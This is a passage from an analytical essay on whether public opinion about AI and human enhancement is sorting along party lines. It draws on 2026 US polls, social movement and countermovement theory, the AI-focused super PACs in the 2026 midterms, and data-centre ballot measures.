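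Religion does not explain the order of the table either. Three religious profiles are almost as favourable as the most favourable secular one, and the cosmopolitan liberals are below average. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which the researchers grouped as religious and traditional, averaged 66 percent favourable, compared with 61 percent in a more secular group that included Sweden, Japan and the United States. The 66 percent excludes the many people in the first group who had no opinion or had never heard of AI.

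The best single predictor of attitudes to AI was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. It was among the ten strongest predictors in at least some of the test runs for every country, and optimists about science were clearly more favourable to AI in nine of the eleven profiles. People who expect science to improve life have some reason to welcome both AI and enhancement, so this optimism could connect attitudes to the two. The World Values analysis did not measure attitudes to enhancement, so it cannot confirm the connection.

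The 0.70 percent figure also makes opinion on AI look more random than it is. When Flanders and Nungsari predicted views on AI from individual answers within each country, their models correctly ranked a person favourable to AI above an unfavourable one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Grouping people into broad outlooks loses much of the information in those answers. The profiles are also somewhat unstable, since changing the program's settings moved many people from one profile to another. But in two versions of the analysis that gave every country the same number of respondents, the profiles still explained only about 1 percent of the variation.

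The bigger gap for the American question is that respondents could only call AI good or bad, not say how strongly they felt, and the main prediction model left out party affiliation. People with the same general values may still divide over AI if their parties tell them to take opposite sides.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best recent data on party because it covers mostly the same Americans twice. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The last column applies the formula from the worked example to the summer figures, treating the parties as equal in size and leaving out independents.

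| Answer | Democrats, spring → summer | Republicans, spring → summer | Party gap (points) | Correlation with party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 | 0.24 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | 18 → 15 | 0.15 |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | 7 → 5 | 0.05 |

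All three gaps narrowed slightly, but each party's figures have a margin of error of about 5 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points in the gap could easily be chance. Still, the data are evidence against rapid sorting over those four months. Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems, rose sharply in both parties, including by 15 points among Republicans. A Quinnipiac poll of Pennsylvania voters in July similarly found that 76 percent would oppose one in their community, a group The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as "a broad swath that includes Democrats, Republicans and independents".

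Partisan differences over AI are largest on issues that already divided the parties. Democrats have long favoured regulation more than Republicans, and 58 percent of them expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Yet the parties were only 6 points apart on whether to prioritise protecting the public. Pew found the same pattern with brain chips in 2021.

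The Annenberg Public Policy Center's most relevant result for enhancement may be that 57 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. If AI speeds the development of a memory implant and doctors first offer it to dementia patients, the implant would arrive through medical research, a use of AI on which the parties agree.

Opinion on AI's overall effect differed more by age and experience with AI than by party. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The share expecting harm was 47 percent among adults under 30 and 30 percent among those over 64. This is another sign that AI's critics do not already form a preservation camp, since young people, especially young men, are usually among the most open to enhancement.

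An NBC News poll from late February and early March found a wider party gap, with 56 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans holding a negative view of AI. That 23-point gap is over three times the gap in expected harm that Annenberg found at about the same time. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues had found almost no gap, with 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans calling AI very or extremely risky for society.

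The way NBC asked may explain part of the larger gap. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the survey also measured the popularity of President Trump, Kamala Harris, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Iran. People who rate AI alongside politicians may think about which politicians like it. They have less reason to do so when asked about risks over the coming years. NBC also surveyed registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other adults. The larger gap still matters, because people will also encounter AI alongside politicians during real campaigns.

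The parties have also switched positions on AI. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about it. By June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt this way, with the Republican share down 9 points since 2023. By 2026, most polls showed that Democrats were more negative than Republicans. Such a quick reversal is more consistent with people taking cues from a president who had embraced the industry than with a deep difference in values.

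Trust in regulators seems to depend on the president too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, even though Democrats want more regulation. A campaign to restrict enhancement could likewise lose some Democratic support whenever a Republican was president.

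### Companies and politicians

People's opinions of companies seem to have changed faster. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

These figures are hard to compare with Annenberg's because Harris measured a change in reputation scores over two years, while Annenberg measured percentages of people in surveys four months apart. Pew's figures show that opinion about the technology also moved over those two years. The change in opinion differed by party in the 2026 Harris poll, where 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their view of AI had become more positive in the past year.

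Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in the same poll is more informative. Anthropic had a party gap of only 1 point. The two companies sell similar products, so their gaps should be similar if people were judging them by their technology. They differ in their relations with the government. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Harris's results suggest that Americans can attach party feelings to one AI company and not to another, though they do not prove that this dispute kept Anthropic's gap small.

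People divide even more over politicians. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI policy. But 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. This suggests that voters have sorted over who is in charge of AI much more than over what they want done with it. The evidence is stronger than the Harris trend because the same people answered both questions at the same time.

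Republicans' support for Trump did not fully extend to his AI policy, either. Seventy-seven percent approved of his performance as president, nearly twice the share who approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure about the policy. City Journal, a conservative magazine, argued in July that AI does not divide the country as most issues do, partly because conservatives disagree about it among themselves.

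Opinion of AI companies and their political allies probably divides along party lines faster than opinion of the technology. This matters for enhancement because the best-known brain implant is made by Elon Musk's company, Neuralink. People who have never thought about human nature may already have an opinion of Musk, so the parties could divide over Neuralink well before they divide over brain implants in general. A similar device from a little-known medical firm might avoid this, at least until "Neuralink" became the common name for any brain implant.

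### Who uses AI and who fears it

Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans, but they use it more at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) followed 17,369 workers through Gallup surveys. In spring 2024, 13.2 percent of Democrats and 9.6 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly. By the first quarter of 2026, the shares were 30.1 and 25 percent.

The party gap in AI use mostly reflects who has which job, rather than the start of two ways of life. Fifty-seven percent of the Democratic responses came from people with a college degree, compared with 30 percent of the Republican ones, and graduates are more likely to work at a desk where AI is useful. When the researchers compared people with the same education, the gap became too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, the gap reversed. A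 Republican accountant is therefore about as likely to use AI as a Democratic one. The study covers only partisans, since it dropped people who had always called themselves independent.

The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 American counties whose workers are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and attributed this to the jobs people do there rather than to ideology.

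Fear of losing work to technology has begun to differ by party. Through 2025, Democratic and Republican workers were about equally likely to think that technology would eliminate their job within five years. In the first quarter of 2026, Bloom and Makridis found a gap of 4.2 points, which differences in education and occupation did not fully explain. The gap is small and based on only one quarter's data. If it lasts, it would mean that Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs had started to differ in whether they expect technology to replace them. People who expect machines to outperform them may see enhancement as either a way to keep up or one more demand from employers.

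A widely reported academic study seems to show that sorting is much further along. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, Dolan (2026) wrote that voters were "already sorting themselves into opposing camps". For the study behind the article, Borwein, Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom they expected to win and lose from AI. The researchers identified four sets of beliefs using latent class analysis, which is closely related to the Swiss survey's method.

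People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers tended to favour policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation of businesses. Optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. According to Dolan, these beliefs also lined up with existing political preferences, which suggests that current parties would absorb the dispute over AI. Hughes later took a similar view of enhancement.

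According to Caltech, the researchers ran the survey behind the headline in November 2023. Republicans were then still the more concerned party in Pew's surveys, so any party alignment the researchers found may since have weakened or even reversed. They also derived the classes from answers about AI, so their method, like the one behind the Swiss profiles, was likely to produce groups that disagreed about AI. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues made the more cautious claim that these beliefs would affect whether and how politicians could use AI for partisan gain. Their study is better evidence that the conditions for a party conflict exist than that one has begun.

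### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

The parties may have moved apart after Annenberg's second survey. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in late September 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Under the worked example's formula, these figures give a correlation with party of about 0.24, which is larger than the 0.15 that Solomon and colleagues found for gene editing but far below the 0.61 in the sorted example.

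Democrats and Republicans may differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In July the shares were 68 and 56 percent. The gap had grown from 5 points to 12, which is suggestive but could be partly chance. Most Republicans still thought AI was advancing too quickly, so their party would be an awkward base for a camp opposed to that view.

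Caution about AI was also too common for the parties to be far apart on every policy. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Even if every opponent had been a Republican, only about a third of Republicans would have been opposed.

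Thirty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Though temporary, this halt had far more support than a total ban on an enhancement, which 6 percent chose in the 2025 experiment. AI has already given many people reasons to restrict what others do, such as a nearby data centre or a threat to their jobs. Few people have experienced anything similar because of an implant. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) nevertheless found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific advances.

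In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov found 63 percent in July. The national total had barely changed, but that does not rule out further sorting into camps.

How much further they move will depend partly on how much voters care about AI. In May, Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) noted that AI ranked only 29th among Americans' most important issues in a survey by the pollster David Shor. If Carsey and Layman are right that people tend to adopt their party's position on issues they care little about, party leaders could sort the public into camps on AI fairly quickly.

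Voters had received no clear signal by September. In NBC's March poll, a third of them called both parties inadequate on AI, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. As in Macy's experiment, a few prominent politicians may be enough to determine which party becomes the critic of AI, and voters who now have mostly the same worries could then start to disagree.

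## Movements, countermovements and the groups now organising

Campaign groups, like politicians, can turn a shared worry into two opposing sides. Suppose a church campaigns against embryo selection. Fertility companies and their customers then have a reason to organise in reply, and their reply gives the church something new to campaign against. Sociologists call a movement organised to oppose another movement's aims a countermovement. Research on countermovements bears mainly on organised conflict, the fourth level of division.

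### How one movement produces another

Until the late 1970s, most sociologists of protest studied one movement at a time, usually in its dealings with a government. Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, suggested thinking of a movement and its opponents as nations at war. One side may be stronger in the streets and the other in the courts, and when one side wins in one place, the conflict moves to another. For example, when supporters of legal abortion won in the Supreme Court, their opponents turned to federal funding. Zald admitted that the comparison is limited because movements are loose collections of groups, many of them use only persuasion, and the state can act as a referee.

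The following year Tahi Mottl, who studied white resistance to school desegregation in Boston, described countermovements as organised attempts to resist or reverse social change. The beliefs behind such resistance are often much older than the organisation. Zald used the term latent movement for people who hold a preference but have not acted on it. The highly religious Americans who told Pew that brain chips meddle with nature fit that description. A rival's campaign can prompt them to act by making a loss look likely if they don't, and by giving them a specific goal, such as defeating a bill. Zald and Bert Useem added in 1987 that "movements create grievances" by attacking interests and adding to other people's burdens, and that organisers on the other side can use those grievances.

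Zald pointed out that people may also despair and give up when a rival movement looks unbeatable. If millions of healthy workers already had memory implants, a campaign to ban the implants might attract fewer volunteers than one started ten years earlier.

In 1996, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out the best-known account of when countermovements appear. They named three conditions: the first movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some population, and political allies are available to help the opposition. Opponents have little reason to organise while a movement is failing, and little left to contest once it has won completely. Conflicts therefore last longest when each side can win something but neither can win outright. Meyer and Staggenborg thought federal systems such as the United States were especially prone to long conflicts, because a side that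 loses in Congress can try a state legislature or a court, and its opponents have to follow it there.

Alabama saw a movement and a countermovement in quick succession in 2024. In February, the state's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped providing IVF, patients protested at the state capitol, and within three weeks a Republican legislature and governor had given clinics legal protection. The ruling was a success for people who think embryos are persons, but it threatened couples in the middle of fertility treatment, who found allies in the governing party. Few of these couples were likely interested in transhumanism, but they would be the natural defenders of embryo screening if a state tried to ban it.

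Each side also has to deal with its own radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a movement's moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. So a church that asked for tighter rules on embryo clinics might gain some support if radicals outside the church vandalised one.

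However, opponents also use a movement's radicals. Harrington's *Imago DEI* (2024), a critique of transhumanism written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, opens with a passage from an online manifesto that predicts a return to "a sexless, genderless slime swarmachine". Very few people who want a better memory would recognise this as their goal, but it gives people a more effective reason to join the other side than anything in Bostrom. A movement's radicals can make its moderates look reasonable to undecided people while also helping its opponents to recruit.

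### Tests of the theory

Environmental politics in the United States fits the three conditions closely. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes how laws passed in the 1960s and 1970s restricted the use of federal land, which threatened ranchers and miners in the western states. Their protest, the Sagebrush Rebellion, began in 1979 and soon had a powerful ally in Ronald Reagan, who put one of its leaders in charge of the Department of the Interior. Its successor, the Wise Use movement, grew from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. Several of its national organisations then moved from land use to climate policy, joining industry coalitions against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

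In *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, Furuta and Bromley (2025) followed at least 162 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found that organisations working against climate policy were more likely to exist where governments had done more to protect the environment. Countries with more oil income, emissions or industry were no more likely to have them. Brulle and Aronczyk note that countermovements are often led by elites whose economic interests are at stake, but Furuta and Bromley's results suggest that financial losses from enhancement may not predict where opposition to it will organise.

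This is only a correlation, but it supports the idea that a movement's success creates its opposition. The measure was also only whether a country had any such organisation, so a three-person institute counted as much as a powerful lobby. Furuta and Bromley think state action matters because it reaches more people than activists do, imposes real burdens and gives opponents a single target. If they are right, opposition could grow fastest in countries whose governments subsidise enhancement, even if enhancement is more popular there than elsewhere.

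The evidence that fits the theory least well comes from places where no movement formed. Researchers usually study famous movements, which makes it seem normal for a threat to produce one. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, describes how he and Hilary Boudet instead picked 20 American communities where companies had proposed environmentally risky energy projects, and then counted the movements. They found only one, which was tame and short-lived, and 24 of the 28 protests across the 20 communities took place in that community. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs.

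McAdam concludes that an objective threat is a poor predictor of protest. People must first see it as a threat to a group they belong to, and they usually need an existing organisation to act through. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 succeeded quickly in part because the town's leading Black ministers backed it and turned their congregations into a protest movement. In forecasting opposition to a memory implant, the number of people it might harm therefore matters less than whether they already belong to a group that meets regularly.

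The two sides also need not be equally strong. Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, compared 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups between 1945 and 2015. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the gun rights groups had steadier income and kept growing for longer. The gun control groups depended much more on the news. In a conflict over enhancement, companies would have money from sales and investors, and churches would have weekly collections, but a small campaign group without steady income might fade between scandals.

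### Supporters of enhancement

Organisations that openly promote transhumanism are small. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998. The writer Zoltan Istvan started the US Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for president in 2016, but received hardly any votes. These groups have exerted very little political pressure, though they have produced a good deal of philosophy.

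Companies and investors have far more money. Neuralink raised about $650 million in 2025. Nucleus Genomics advertised embryo screening in the New York subway that autumn with the slogan "Have your best baby". Preventive, a company researching how to edit embryos to prevent disease, announced about $30 million in funding from backers including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company backed by OpenAI. Investors in the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, include Peter Thiel and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

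These businesses want customers and regulatory approval, and most would probably rather not lead a cause. Zald noticed something similar about nuclear power in the 1970s. Its opponents formed a mass movement, while its supporters behaved like an industry lobby with plenty of technical expertise, and he found it hard to imagine them marching on Washington. A march for the law student's memory implant is just as hard to imagine. Patients and hopeful parents do march, as they did in Alabama, but they would be defending a treatment rather than an enhancement.

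The overlap between investors in AI and investors in human enhancement could matter more than the amount either group invests. Distrust of Altman because of AI could spread to embryo editing, much as distrust of Musk could spread to Neuralink. De Garis expected opponents of AI to put the Cyborgs in the same camp as the Cosmists. The shared investors make that an easy mistake, though in a few cases the grouping would be accurate.

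### Opponents of enhancement

Harrington's essay gives the fullest conservative argument against enhancement and also warns other conservatives. She traces the dispute to medieval philosophy. Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, held that each thing has a nature and a purpose. William of Ockham denied that anyone could know these by reason, which eventually left people free to treat the natural world as material to reshape. Harrington thinks that since the contraceptive pill, people have been doing to their own bodies what the Industrial Revolution did to the landscape.

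Harrington argues that conservatives face opposition both from a left that would erase every natural difference in the name of equality and from what she calls Right-modernism, a current within the right that pursues artificial general intelligence, gene editing for intelligence and an end to death. Traditionalists and Right-modernists cooperate against the left, even though only the traditionalists need to believe in a fixed human nature. Harrington does not want to expel the Right-modernists. She thinks they can keep pursuing excellence as long as they accept that there is a human nature to excel at.

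It would be hard to build a large coalition around her argument. She says transhumanism began with the contraceptive pill, and an opponent of brain implants who hears this may well conclude that she has been a transhumanist for years and doesn't object to it. She also blames the left for the attack on human nature, although some of the most persistent critics of embryo selection are progressives.

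The Center for Genetics and Society in California is the clearest example. It supports abortion rights and has campaigned for more than two decades against heritable gene editing, mainly on grounds of equality and the history of eugenics. Disability advocates object that ranking embryos by their genes treats disabled lives as less worth starting. These groups agree with the Ethics and Public Policy Center about much of what embryo companies sell, though they disagree with it about nearly everything else to do with reproduction. Such alliances can be brief, as the 2002 petition on embryo research shows. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies also called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

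The populist right reaches a larger audience. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has a regular contributor on transhumanism, Joe Allen, who treats chatbots, brain chips and gene editing as parts of one project. In October 2025 Bannon also signed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, organised the statement, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, was another signatory. Such campaigns increasingly describe themselves as "pro-human". The phrase is useful because it doesn't commit anyone to a view on embryo screening, and the coalition would probably shrink if it did.

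### The churches and *Magnifica Humanitas*

McAdam thinks a movement needs members who already meet and leaders they trust, and religious bodies have both. In 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution urging caution about IVF and the destruction of embryos. The Catholic Church rejects IVF altogether, and therefore any selection among IVF embryos. The Vatican's 2008 instruction *Dignitas Personae* also rejected genetic engineering for purposes other than treatment and warned that it would encourage a eugenic mentality.

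In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching that bishops, schools and parishes then take up. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes it as a warning about AI and technology more generally, and reports that conservative sceptics of AI received it well. Their response is weak evidence of a Catholic campaign against enhancement, because it concerned AI. But a priest preaching on the encyclical could extend its argument to embryo enhancement using existing doctrine, and the Church has more local branches than any other opponent of both AI and enhancement.

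The Church's members often ignore its teaching on reproduction. Most American Catholics support access to IVF, and a great many have used contraception. The Church has more control over its institutions. Catholic hospitals, which care for roughly one in seven American hospital patients, already refuse to provide IVF. If surgeons began offering memory implants to healthy people, these hospitals could refuse to provide them without waiting for a law. Such a refusal would be an early sign of the separate institutions that mark organised conflict, though a mild one, because patients could go to another hospital nearby.

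### Enhancement in the law

Legislators have restricted some enhancements, mostly with little opposition. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that binds about thirty countries, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and forbids any intended to alter the genomes of descendants. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for approved serious conditions, so they cannot offer to select embryos by intelligence scores.

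Since late 2015, the US Congress has included a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A House subcommittee left the clause out in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks with bipartisan support. For a decade hardly any organised group has fought the ban or needed to defend it, perhaps because no company was ready to sell what it prohibits. Preventive and its rivals may now prompt more groups to take a side.

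American states have been more interested in protecting people who refuse implants. Wisconsin passed a law in 2006 against forcing anyone to have a microchip implanted, and several other states followed. In 2024 Colorado and California extended privacy protection to data from devices that record brain activity, and Colorado's legislature did so almost unanimously. Under these laws the law student could still get a memory implant, but her employer couldn't require one, or the manufacturer would be limited in what it could do with her data. This matches the gap between refusing enhancement and forbidding it in the 2025 experiment. Supporters and opponents of enhancement can both vote for such laws.

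### The three conditions in 2026

Embryo selection comes closer than brain implants to meeting Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions.

| Condition | Embryo selection | Implants for healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| The movement shows signs of success | Companies sell it and advertise it openly | Trials are limited to patients |
| It threatens some population | Religious and disability groups already object; selected children are too young to compete with anyone | Rivals at work might lose out, but this has yet to happen |
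| Opponents have political allies | Some in each party, with a majority in neither | Mostly critics of AI, who have other priorities |

The first condition is the most secure. A subway advertisement gave opponents a very clear sign of success, and it reached many people who had never heard of a polygenic score. Brain implants will give opponents very little to campaign against if they remain treatments for paralysis.

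Disability advocates and people who think embryos are persons already feel threatened by enhancement. Both groups are organised, but neither is large enough to win on its own. People who would lose jobs, promotions or university places to someone enhanced could be a much larger group, but that group does not exist yet. McAdam's evidence suggests it might not organise even if it did. An unenhanced accountant who misses a promotion may never learn that a rival's implant was the reason, and such people have no obvious place to meet.

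Opponents would have the most trouble finding allies. The American Conservative divides the right into three camps on AI. The sceptics, mainly religious conservatives and populists, include Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis. Techno-optimists such as the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen are the smallest camp, but they have dominated policy in the Trump administration. Most elected Republicans belong to a third, loosely pro-business camp that usually sides with the optimists. Trump has also promoted IVF, so a Republican who attacked embryo clinics would be opposing the president as well as Silicon Valley.

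Many Democrats would like to regulate technology billionaires, but a party that defends reproductive choice will find it awkward to tell women which embryos they may transfer. For now, opponents of enhancement have some sympathetic politicians in both parties but can't rely on either party. That is enough support to win a hearing or block a bill in some states, but probably not to pass a national ban beyond the one on edited embryos.

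### AI factions in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 tested whether the factions in AI politics match the parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies six. The Tech Right wants rapid development and few rules. The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for the leading companies. AI Populists object mainly to who controls the technology. MAGA Populists, on the right, distrust the big technology companies. The other two, AI Ethics and the Pragmatists, influence policy but spent nothing on candidates.

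AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million. The Tech Right spent $27.9 million of this, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. The two largest networks each set up separate groups for Democrats and Republicans.

| Network | Main backers | Group for Democrats | Group for Republicans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (Tech Right) | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Think Big | American Mission | Lost the three competitive general-election races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
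| Public First (AI Safety) | Anthropic and some of its staff | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |

In Florida's 25th district, the network that wanted fewer AI rules supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while the network that wanted more supported a Republican, Scott Singer. Both choices were the opposite of what the parties' usual positions on regulation would suggest. The AI industry was also divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the first network, and much of the second network's money came from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

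The populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had the most impressive record. They opposed ten candidates they associated with the industry, and all ten lost (eleven if Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice). Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that Democratic wave. The wave could also explain why the safety network's Democrats did so much better than its Republicans. The results are therefore little evidence that AI changed anyone's vote, though they are good evidence of how donors wanted to divide the parties.

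The Alliance for a Better Future is hard to place in either camp, which suggests that the camps have not hardened. Gage describes it as a pro-AI group that backed Republicans and worked alongside the Tech Right. The American Conservative calls it a socially conservative AI policy group and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. The group may contain both views, or it may have supported candidates for other reasons.

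Voters gave a clearer answer on data centres. Ten states had a total of 41 local ballot measures, almost half of them in Ohio, and opponents of development won 40. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of such projects. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that passed restrictions.

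Somebody in each of these places had already got a measure on to the ballot, so they cannot show how often a data centre provokes a movement. McAdam's 20 communities suggest that such movements may be uncommon. Still, 40 out of 41 is far more agreement across parties than one would expect from a national argument about AI. Residents were voting on electricity bills, water and a particular site. Many also disliked what the buildings stood for, and in focus groups some called them "soulless" places where nobody worked.

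Opponents of enhancement could not easily copy this success. Neighbours get a vote on a data centre because it needs land and planning permission, but the law student's neighbours would have no say over an implant. Local campaigns could target fertility clinics, but most of the clinics' patients want ordinary IVF, as Alabama's legislators discovered. The conflict over enhancement is more likely to take place in state legislatures, in courts and over insurance rules, where small organised groups have an advantage and ordinary voters rarely decide anything directly.

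### How much voters cared

Two polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered in the election. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Mills reports that in a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, only 1 percent named AI as the issue that drove their vote, placing it last on the list.

The questions measured different things. In the exit poll, a voter could call prices, health care, immigration and AI all major factors, but if she had to name what drove her vote, she would probably say prices. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about a power bill could say yes without having any view of AI. Both results can be right, in which case many people consider the issue but hardly anyone puts it first. Cygnal's respondents still placed AI companies and data centres alongside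 health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

The 56 percent are an opportunity for parties, since voters who care only a little about an issue tend to follow their leaders. The 1 percent may matter more to a movement. In a midterm electorate of over a hundred million, they would be about a million people, many times the membership of any AI campaign group. There is no comparable figure for enhancement yet, because pollsters have had no reason to include it in their lists of issues.

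Democratic politicians appear to be taking up criticism of AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 possible presidential candidates between January and mid-October, in which mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. The increase in criticism of AI itself may be smaller, because the analysis counted mentions of technology in general, including school phone bans, and a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation commissioned it. Republicans remained divided between voters who worry about AI and a president who has embraced the industry.

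In the South Carolina Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. The Tech Right's network had spent at least $3.2 million supporting Graham. Other Democrats will probably copy the tactic whether or not it made the difference. The factions therefore still cut across party lines in donations and local votes, but the people competing to lead one party are moving to the same side.

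Many of the likeliest members of a preservation camp are Republican evangelicals, but the Democratic Party is the one becoming more critical of technology companies. Some might follow Hawley and try to change their own party, while others might decide that beating Democrats matters more than stopping brain chips. A religious opponent of embryo selection could come to share a view of Silicon Valley with politicians she has voted against all her life. Cross-party pressure groups would have to keep that alliance together without much help from either party.

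### Violence

A few people have attacked AI or biotechnology targets, mostly alone. The deadliest was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. His victims included the geneticist Charles Epstein, and his manifesto condemned genetic engineering along with most of modern technology.

In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying chemicals for the bomb. The clinic's stored embryos survived. The bomber believed that nobody should be born at all, and presumably objected just as strongly to births without embryo screening, so the attack is not good evidence of opposition to reproductive technology in particular.

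AI became a target in April 2026. Police in San Francisco arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and someone fired repeatedly into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, leaving a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt. The three attacks since 2025 killed only the Palm Springs bomber, and none targeted people for having or selling an enhancement.

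De Garis's forecast requires organised groups that repeatedly choose such targets and have supporters who protect them. Simpson and colleagues' experiments suggest that isolated attacks might help moderate critics of AI by making a request for safety rules seem mild by comparison. That would be less likely if politicians succeeded in blaming a whole movement, including campaigners who had never considered violence, for one man's bomb.

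## Technology conflicts that hardened

Past conflicts over technology can show how a disagreement becomes a lasting division, but they make this outcome look more common than it is. Historians have written extensively about abortion and nuclear power because people fought over them for decades. Histories of conflict leave out technologies such as contact lenses, which caused no major struggle.

### The selection problem

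Suppose ten of 100 important technologies divide the public badly. If historians study nine of those ten and eighteen of the other ninety, someone who reads all twenty-seven histories will conclude that one important technology in three divides the public badly, when the true figure is one in ten.

Famous cases can also mislead people about causes. Even if a distrusted company appears in every bitter conflict, distrust may not be the cause, because distrusted companies may be just as common in disputes that faded. Comparing places that reacted differently to the same technology, or even the same accident, partly corrects for this problem.

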